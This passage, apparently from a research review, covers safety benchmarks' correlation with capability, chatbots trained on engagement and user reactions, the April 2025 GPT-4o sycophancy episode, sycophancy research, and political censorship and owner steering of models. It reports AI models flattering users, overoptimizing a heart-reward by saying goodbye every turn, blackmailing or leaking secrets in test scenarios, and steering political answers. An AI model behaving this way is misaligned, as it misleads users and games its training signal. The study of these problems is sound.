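Here $c$ is a model's stated confidence and $p_c$ is the share of answers it gets right at that confidence. Only the first part measures calibration. Suppose one model always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while another always states 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better. The second model scores worse only because it is less accurate. On a general knowledge test, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with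 20.1% for a measure based on the first part alone.

A high correlation can also be misread as showing that an improvement in safety is unreal. A car that recognises pedestrians more accurately is safer, even if the improvement comes from a better vision model. Ren and colleagues would reply that safety researchers should leave such problems to general progress and work on those that will remain. This is advice about priorities, and it depends on the trend continuing.

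Rank correlation also ignores the size of differences. If five models score 50.1, 50.2, 50.3, 50.4 and 50.5 in order of capability, the correlation is 100%, even though capability has barely affected the score. A safety technique that raised one of them to 70 would still stand out. One of the researchers conceded this point in the comments on *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, a forum post about the study, and said they could have made it explicit. The results also depend on which models and capability benchmarks are included. Companies with the largest models may do the most safety training, which would create a correlation that capability did not cause.

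Ren and colleagues also suggest why people mislabel capability research as safety research. Readers tend to assume that anything from a well-known safety team is about safety, companies want to look responsible, and applicants adapt their proposals to what funders want. These explanations are plausible, but the study has no data on how often each applies.

### Later studies of safety benchmarks

Several studies from 2026 revisit the problem with newer models, though none repeats the 2024 method exactly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They grouped benchmarks said to measure the same thing and checked whether those in each group ranked the models in a similar order. For safety benchmarks, the agreement was often weak. Two benchmarks with the same label may therefore measure different kinds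 of safety, even if both measure something other than capability. Desai and colleagues allow that the concept might have several parts, but in that case a single score can't represent all of them.

They also confirmed one of the earlier findings. Accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias. Ren and colleagues had found a correlation of 76.8% between capability and scores on the BBQ questions whose text makes the right answer clear. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model.

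Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, used up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 to examine four benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that take actions with software tools. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. Models' scores on a general knowledge test had a correlation of 0.76 with their main R-Judge scores, but only 0.16 with the share of harmless records they correctly recognised.

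That main score, called F1, combines two quantities: how many unsafe records a model catches, and how often it is right when it says "unsafe". In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that says "unsafe" every time catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} = 0.69.$$

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this, although each could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. A developer who chose a model by its F1 score could end up favoring one that labels every record unsafe.

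Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. Among seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records seemed to be worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. This is a reason to be careful with the weaker correlations in the 2024 study.

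The more capable of these newer models did not reliably behave better either. Across 21 of them, the more knowledgeable ones were somewhat less likely to avoid blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios (−0.44). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, describes similar but preliminary findings from several teams, in which more capable agents were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own.

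The correlations for human preferences have not been similarly updated. Desai and colleagues left out benchmarks that need human judges or more than one turn of conversation, which excludes Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench. The other two studies concern agents. The figures of 62.1% and 78.7% therefore describe models from the generation of Llama 3 and Mixtral, and might be quite different for the far more capable models of late 2026.

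## Deployed chatbots tuned on users' reactions

A company with a popular chatbot can collect preference data without hiring raters, by recording whether users send another message or leave, ask for a different reply, or tap a heart or a thumb. Several companies have trained on such reactions and published the results. Most of the evidence comes from A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product and compare how the groups behave.

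### Engagement as the training signal

Chai Research runs an app where millions of daily users chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company trained reward models to keep users talking.

The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which the team had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary conversation data made it dull. At each turn it wrote four candidate replies, and a small reward model chose which one to send. Training changed only the reward model, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments.

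The labels came from ordinary use of the app. One reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a new one, and a third whether both would happen. For 30 days, the team assigned a separate group of new users to each reward model, and another group used the chatbot without a reward model. Retention on day 30 is the share of a group that used the app on the 30th day after their first conversation.

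| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a new reply | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of the comparison group were still active on day 30, a gain of 30.3% would mean about 13% in the test group. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the combined signal's small lead over the second may be due to chance. The signal that produced the longest conversations was the worst of the three at bringing people back, which suggests that a company has to choose its label carefully even if it only wants engagement.

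Each tenfold increase in the reward model's training data, up to 24 million examples, added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the model ten times larger added only 5. A method that needed a tenth of the data would therefore let a much smaller app match Chai's results. A method that tolerated wrong labels would also help, since people also stop chatting for reasons unrelated to the conversation. Both improvements would fit the model more closely to engagement, whether or not the conversations benefited users.

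The study measures only engagement and ratings, so it doesn't show that anyone was harmed. People may return to an app because they enjoy it. The study is also a company's report on its own product, and it is unfinished, with "X%" still in places where results belong.

### Hearts and engagement at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further and retrained the chatbot itself. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can react to a reply with a heart, but do so for only about 0.1% of replies. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

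| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The version with 28% more hearts was clearly less helpful, and its safety score also fell, although the paper's introduction says that the method achieved the increase "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

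The model with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye at every turn, even though the user kept writing. This is a case of overoptimization. People often leave a heart when a conversation ends, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have received one. Han and colleagues suggest that preventing this may require more robust reward models.

A more robust reward model would probably stop the goodbyes. It would be much less likely to change the other visible effect, a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks, because users apparently like that tone. Users also seldom give a heart to a chatbot that turns down their request, even when it should, so the reward model penalised some appropriate refusals. More robustness would probably not fix this either, because even a perfect predictor of hearts would be biased against refusing. Filtering the training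 data barely helped, and the team relied on the separate safety reward instead.

Fixing the chatbot's goodbyes would also make it better at holding people's attention. Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where dependence is a particular concern.

Meta has also trained AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger with engagement as the stated goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions. Meta trained the main reward model on annotators' comparisons of how engaging replies were. It also used predictions of whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up to help select further training examples.

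The team tested each new version on users for a week. They measured breadth (how regularly the average user engaged) and depth (how much people who used the characters engaged with them). Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved on the baseline, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Version 12 was the exception. Among real users, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. On conversations from users, the reward model had scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but on internal test conversations the figure was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimised too hard against an unreliable reward model. They decided to keep the win rate on user conversations below 65%, and ideally near 60%. Engagement rose again in the following versions, and version 14 increased breadth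 by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%.

Other things changed between versions, so the new limit may not account for all of the improvement. But the episode closely matches the theory of overoptimization, and robustness researchers recommend this kind of remedy. Here it made a product more engaging. Whether it also made the product safer depends on how the extra engagement affected users, which the engagement figures don't measure.

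### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The update unintentionally made the model flatter users excessively. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had seen that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

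In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) called this account "relatively thin" but welcomed the company's longer follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

According to the longer account, OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, and their relative weights shape its behaviour. The April update combined several changes, including to the use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

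A small calculation shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose that an honest answer beats a flattering one by 0.1 on the primary signal, and a new signal favours the flattering answer by 0.5. If the new signal gets 10% of the weight, the honest answer still wins:

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.04.$$

Now add another signal with the same bias and the same weight. The honest answer loses:

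$$0.8 \times 0.1 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = -0.02.$$

A team that tested each signal separately would have found no problem. These numbers are invented because OpenAI's accounts don't include the weights. Only some of OpenAI's changes involved reward signals.

OpenAI released the model after its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly off", but none of the release checks tested for sycophancy. The company trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was hardly an independent check, because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the model had been trained to win.

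OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and publish the known limitations of each update. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback, and to let users choose between personalities.

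Methods that tolerate random errors would not have prevented the episode. They discount accidental clicks, but they would have learned users' general tendency to reward agreement because it is not random. A more cautious way of combining the signals might have worked. For their own chatbot, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a reply for its predicted hearts only if it already scores well on helpfulness. A similar rule would have prevented thumbs-up ratings from outweighing OpenAI's primary signal. This supports the claim that more robust methods make machine learning safer, but the protection depends on having a primary signal that discourages flattery, and a company that put engagement first could use the same rule to protect engagement.

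Nobody outside OpenAI can check its explanation. The company calls it an "early assessment", and the accounts contain no measurements of how much each change contributed. Fully separating the effects of three changes would require training and comparing eight versions, one for each combination. Meta's experiment with hearts is better evidence about cause and effect because only one weight varied, though Meta also withheld some of its figures. All these companies choose which results to publish, so the published cases can't show how often training on users' reactions goes wrong.

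Sycophancy has since become a much larger issue for OpenAI. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) mention high-profile cases that others have linked to sycophantic chatbots, including reinforced delusions, a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide. They report that such cases led to lawsuits against the company and a backlash from users who had come to depend on GPT-4o. These links don't establish that flattery caused the deaths, or that the short-lived April update contributed to them.

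### Why approval can reward flattery

An early study by researchers mostly at Anthropic looked for the cause in preference data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 comparisons in which people had chosen the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. The team then used these features to predict people's choices:

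$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

The value of $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature matters when the others stay the same, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. Truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed the probability that an answer was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

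Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

Newer evidence suggests that the bias in human choices is weaker and more uneven than this implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) analysed three datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues used. A language model rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It also judged whether the user's claim was valid, because agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy.

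| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers playing users) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (real users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The gap is the share of preferred answers that were more agreeable minus the share that were less agreeable. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate, which weakens the idea that people simply like flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues work at Meta, which has an interest in that conclusion, but their results also give product developers reason for concern. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena most resembles thumbs-up data because its users judge replies to their own messages. When those users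 made moral or interpersonal claims that were wrong, the gap was more than twice as large as it was overall.

A modest bias can grow in training. In HH-RLHF, when one answer was more agreeable than the other, people preferred it 59% of the time. Suppose a model starts out agreeing half the time and only agreeableness affects the score. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeable answer scores $\ln(0.59/0.41)$, or 0.36, higher. The best policy then agrees 67% of the time with a drift penalty $\beta$ of 0.5, and 97% of the time with a $\beta$ of 0.1.

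*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises a more general result by Shapira and colleagues. The direction of the change depends on the covariance between agreement and learned reward, measured on answers from the starting model. For light optimization, this means that the rate of agreement changes by roughly

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta}{\beta},$$

where $p$ is the initial rate of agreement and $\Delta$ is how much higher agreeing answers score on average. A reward model with less noise would estimate $\Delta$ more precisely. If people really do favour agreement, $\Delta$ would stay positive.

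*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove the bias, because a comparison can't separate a better answer from a more agreeable one. The gap of only 1.5 points in Community Alignment counts against the strongest version of this argument, since different raters, prompts and instructions produced data with almost no overall preference for agreement. Sharma and colleagues got less sycophantic answers using the Claude 2 reward model by adding a request for truthfulness to the conversation it scored. This changed what the model rewarded and required no new labels.

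Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues examined three open models whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. On three tests of sycophancy, the models' scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy before reinforcement learning. They found that optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

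These results seriously challenge the common view that human preferences make chatbots sycophantic. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), the earlier evidence was mostly observational and did not separate the effects of the reward from those of the training algorithm. But the open models learned from fixed datasets, so the findings of Yang and colleagues are weaker evidence about products that learn continually from their users. The findings are also compatible with OpenAI's account, in which the new signal amplified a tendency the primary signal had been restraining.

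Some sycophancy arises after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement across 14 models rose by about 7 percentage points. Memory features can supply similar information, and better training labels would not necessarily stop a model from using it this way.

### What flattery does to the people who rate it

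Rewarding flattery could do harm if flattery does more than make conversations pleasant. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) tested the effects of flattery on 2,405 people in the US. It added a third experiment to the two in a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, which had 1,604 participants.

The team first compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. On Reddit posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

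In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. On scales from 1 to 7, participants whose chatbot endorsed their actions rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship than those whose chatbot disapproved.

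The effects on participants' judgement were larger in the other two experiments, where they imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. The team also analysed participants' letters to the other person in the dispute, and found an apology or admission of fault in 75% of those written after a disapproving reply and 50% of those written after a flattering one.

Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the flattering chatbot more and were about 13% more willing to consult it again. Some described it as "objective" or "honest". In the new experiment, researchers told some people that a reply came from an AI system and others that it came from a person, though AI had written all the replies. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from AI, but it influenced them just as much.

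Cheng and colleagues argue that training on immediate satisfaction has probably already pushed models towards appeasement. Their experiments strongly support one part of this argument, that people can prefer advice that makes them less willing to put things right. But the researchers did not train a model on the ratings. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to participants' stated willingness to return, measured straight after the conversation. The participants' real relationships may also have recovered anyway.

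Both versions took a side, so the difference in ratings is between approval and disapproval. A tactful answer that acknowledged someone's feelings but still questioned their behaviour might lower ratings less than the disapproving version did. The team tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval.

Robust methods can't fix these ratings, because the ratings accurately record what people approve of, which is not always what benefits them. A more useful label might record whether someone had made up with their friend a month later, or still thought the advice was good. Such labels are slow and expensive to collect, so sample-efficient methods could help a company that wanted to use them, though the task would still be hard. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as retention, are much harder to predict from individual replies. Retention is also a poor substitute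 for asking people how things turned out, because the participants in these experiments were more willing to return to the chatbot that had given them worse advice.

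## Use by governments and owners, and the rules that apply

Unlike OpenAI, which did not intend ChatGPT to flatter people, some governments and owners want their models to withhold facts or favour one side. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that alignment research is improving the tools for doing this. They argue that alignment methods can serve any purpose, and that states and companies already use them for censorship and manipulation.

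All alignment suppresses or changes some outputs, so Ball and Hackemann need a way to tell misuse from ordinary safety training. They propose two tests, which apply whatever the method. A use is misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information. It is also misuse if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors and harms users who can neither see nor challenge the decision. The human rights test allows training a model to refuse to explain how to build a bomb, but counts training it to hide a massacre as misuse. The private interests test is much wider, and could cover a chatbot that favours its owner's products without telling users.

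Ball and Hackemann compare three points at which someone can control what a model says:

| | Filtering the initial training data | Preference training and similar methods | Controls at the time of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The whole training process | The model's weights | The running system |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
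| Ease of changing it | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of the change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and "depth" means how deeply a method changes the model itself. If developers remove every mention of an event from the training data, the model will lack knowledge of it. Preference training mostly changes what a model does with knowledge it still has, and further training can undo it. Controls at the time of use include filters and the system prompt, a set of hidden instructions placed before each conversation. These controls don't change the model, and an owner can alter them immediately.

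An owner can steer a model through preference training by choosing comparisons that favour an ideology, or by recruiting and briefing annotators who share it. Methods that train a model on written principles are easier to redirect, because the owner only has to edit them.

### Censorship in Chinese models

China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before launch.

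The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, also tests the models. A July 2024 article in the Financial Times, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, described officials putting batches of questions to models from ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies. According to another 2024 news report, cited by Ball and Hackemann, companies must prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are safe, as well as 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of the prompts to be refused concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

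Ball and Hackemann present these lists as evidence that governments have repurposed alignment training. But the lists specify what a model must do, which a company can achieve in several ways. It could turn each prompt into a comparison in which the refusal is preferred, train the model to imitate refusals, or filter out the prompt. Imitation is simpler than preference learning here because the required response is known in advance.

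A shortage of labels wouldn't hold such a company back either. At the five minutes per comparison that Gleave and Irving assumed, 10,000 comparisons would take one person about five months. More sample-efficient methods would therefore matter less to a state than to a small group.

Several studies have measured the resulting censorship. In one, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the other five refused at most 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

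The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. Switching from Chinese to English changed refusal rates much less than switching from a Chinese model to a foreign one, so Chinese-language training data probably can't explain the whole gap. Pan and Xu caution that they have not shown that regulation caused the gap.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. They changed little more than the place names between requests, to isolate the political element. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Four American models showed the same pattern more weakly, refusing 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in the foreign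 democracy.

The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests involving collective action, even when it supported the government. They refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 24% of requests to express support for it. This looks much more like a political policy than general caution, but Liu and colleagues could not tell whether the refusals came from the training data, later training or filters.

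In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested a copy of DeepSeek's R1 model that people can run on their own computers, to rule out filters as the cause of its censorship. The copy still censored its answers, so the censorship must be in the weights. They collected about 10,030 prompts that triggered it, leaving out any that other companies' models treated as unsafe. For 97.3% of these prompts, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China, and for the rest it refused outright. Naseh and colleagues suspect that the censorship comes from a decision made during training or alignment, but they do not establish which stage was responsible.

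According to its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained one reward model on 66,000 preference pairs and another on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe under the company's own guidelines. These figures don't show whether any of the labels concerned politics.

In the chat services that most people use, filters outside the model do much of the censorship. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested five services in March 2025 with 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They repeated each of the 240 versions five times. Filters blocked 186 versions at least once on Baidu's service, 117 on Kimi, 88 on DeepSeek, 62 on Qwen and 14 on Doubao. In one case, Qwen's model answered "Who is the leader of China?" by naming Xi Jinping,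 and the service then replaced the answer with an error message.

The services were very consistent in blocking questions before the model answered, but much less consistent in blocking answers. Of 349 cases in which a service blocked its answer to a question at least once, it did so all five times in only 29. Ablove and colleagues argue that alignment alone is too unreliable to satisfy strict censorship laws, which is why companies add filters.

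Training on ordinary text, without any preference data, can also change a model's politics. *"Multi-part case study on China's media"* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a *Nature* study in which researchers further trained Meta's Llama 2 on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time.

The Chinese case is therefore strong evidence that a state can make developers build its political aims into AI, but only circumstantial evidence about preference learning. It also suggests that unreliable training hinders censors. If training became more dependable, companies could rely less on filters. As Liu and colleagues note, a filter affects only the company's own service, whereas every copy of a model includes the restrictions in its weights.

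### Grok and its owner

Ball and Hackemann's main example of a private owner is Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok. Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with on subjects such as left-wing violence, and Grok's tone soon changed.

The reported changes came through the system prompt. In July 2025, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims it could substantiate. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the non-profit CivAI, explained in Fortune (2025) that such an edit can change a chatbot's behaviour quickly without a full update.

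Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. xAI blamed a code update that had accidentally brought back old instructions and was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concluded that Grok's training had probably also contributed.

The Decoder reported that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, although its system prompt did not tell it to. Willison thought the most likely explanation was that the model "knows" who owns the company that built it. Training presumably produced this tendency, but the episode does not show that preference data was responsible or that anyone intended it.

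Grok is good evidence of an owner's power over a model, but hardly any evidence about preference learning. For an owner who controls a capable model, writing an instruction costs far less than collecting thousands of judgements. In the persuasion experiments, a simple prompt could also do about as much as a reward model. However, the July posts show how crude an instruction can be. An owner who wanted a steady political slant without such embarrassments might find preference training worth the expense.

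### Objections to the warning

Governments can censor AI without alignment methods. They can ban foreign models, as China has done, and the evidence on filters also supports this claim. But a ban deprives the country of a useful product, and a filter can only remove an answer, whereas a trained model can replace it with one that reads like ordinary information.

This kind of control may be growing. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) found that, in one family of Chinese models, refusals of politically sensitive questions fell from 25% to zero over three generations, while steering towards the official narrative rose to the top of the study's scale. A single AI model assigned the steering scores, so they are better evidence of a trend than of its exact size.

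Another objection is that the law already restrains abuse, at least in liberal democracies. Courts can stop a government from imposing censorship, and the EU bans some forms of manipulation. Ball and Hackemann reply that these protections require a strong rule of law and officials who can check even foreign models. Many countries have no comparable legislation. The US Constitution would probably prevent the government from ordering a company to censor its model, but it might also protect a company that chose to slant its model.

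Others may take the danger so seriously that they want alignment research to stop. A libertarian version of this view holds that adults should decide for themselves what to read, and that nobody expects Microsoft to inspect every document written in Word. On this view, jailbreaks are a safeguard for freedom, like the private networks people use to get around internet censorship.

Ball and Hackemann want the research to continue. They cite suicides that others have linked to poorly aligned chatbots, and warn that models without safeguards would help criminals and terrorists. They expect the stakes to rise as AI systems act with less supervision, and say that with artificial general intelligence, it would be "absolutely critical" for alignment to be as secure and robust as possible.

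These are good reasons not to abandon alignment, but they don't show which further improvements are worthwhile. Ball and Hackemann do not compare the harm that a given improvement would prevent with the misuse it would assist. Stopping alignment work now would do little to stop existing censors, who already have filters, system prompts and published training methods. The conflict is greatest for work on resisting jailbreaks, because it protects a censor's model as well as a responsible company's.

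### Laws and company policies on manipulation

Some rules apply to manipulation whatever method produced it. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit people's vulnerabilities, if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It covers systems that have the effect of distorting people's behaviour as well as those designed to do so. A company might therefore break the law even if it only trained its chatbot on thumbs-up ratings.

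The ban has applied since February 2025. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that extended deadlines for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cooley. But the regulation withdrew no obligation that already applied, according to *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*, and it added two practices to the eight that Article 5 already banned. The additions concern "nudification" apps and child sexual abuse material, and Digital Policy Alert lists them as in force from 2 December 2026.

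The requirement of significant harm makes Article 5 hard to apply to political persuasion. Shifting one voter's opinion by a few points hardly counts as significant harm to that voter, but shifting millions of opinions that much could change an election. Akbulut and colleagues likewise warn that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society.

Developers also can't test directly for significant harm before release, because causing it would be unethical. Article 5 probably restricts censorship even less, since a model that won't discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre withholds information without obviously injuring the user.

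The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation among the major risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess and reduce. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the Code, like the Act, defines manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from advanced models. It said it would deal with the risk through its rules for users, including limits on political campaigning, and by watching for misuse. Google DeepMind did the opposite in September, adding harmful manipulation to its equivalent policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. Its framework report on Gemini 3 Pro included early results from the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues.

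Both policies mainly address what users can do with a model. Each company also writes its own policy and decides whether it has complied. Neither policy would do much to restrain an owner who wanted to slant the company's model.

China's rules also regulate what a model does and largely leave the method to the developer. Such a law can therefore either forbid misuse or require it, depending on who writes it.

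### Auditing models and keeping a choice of them

Ball and Hackemann's main technical proposal is verifiable alignment, which would let outsiders check what values a model follows and what it withholds. They want developers to disclose their training data, methods and policies, at least to independent auditors. If a developer refuses, or a state is responsible for the misuse, they want standard tests that anyone can run from outside. These would cover political bias and suppressed information in many countries.

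Outside tests can detect a slant without establishing whether training, a prompt or a filter produced it, but they are hard to design. Refusals are the easiest thing to count, and a test that counted only refusals would have missed the models in Frank's study that steered their answers. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, 23% of the models' political answers were deflections, such as directing the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English.

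Conversely, a refusal is not always censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) notes that some responses counted as refusals came from models that said they did not know the political figure. AI judges also make mistakes. In Frank's study, they reported political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did. In an early screen with eight prompts per condition, many models appeared to treat China differently, but most of these effects disappeared with 32 prompts per condition.

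Auditors would need to test the service that people use, because a downloaded copy of the model may lack the service's filters. To find out how a company had produced a slant, they would also need the company's cooperation. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that outsiders can't tell how much of a closed model's behavior comes from its weights and how much from its filters.

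The choice of auditor also matters, because a government has much more reason to look for a rival's propaganda than for its own. The US State and Commerce Departments have tested how closely Chinese models follow Beijing's positions, according to Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025). Censors can use the same kind of test. The tens of thousands of questions that Chinese companies must prepare already serve as a benchmark of whether a model has the values the state requires.

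Ball and Hackemann also want many competing models to remain available, because they think no single model can be neutral. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, and found ideological differences between models from different regions and also among American models.

Many models do not necessarily provide many independent views and, as with ensembles of reward models, adding more helps only if they have different faults. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered with China's regulator, according to CEIAS, a think tank, and all of them had to follow the same content rules. Models from competing companies may also learn from the same text. In the *Nature* study, Claude and GPT models described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in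 English between 69% and 88% of the time.

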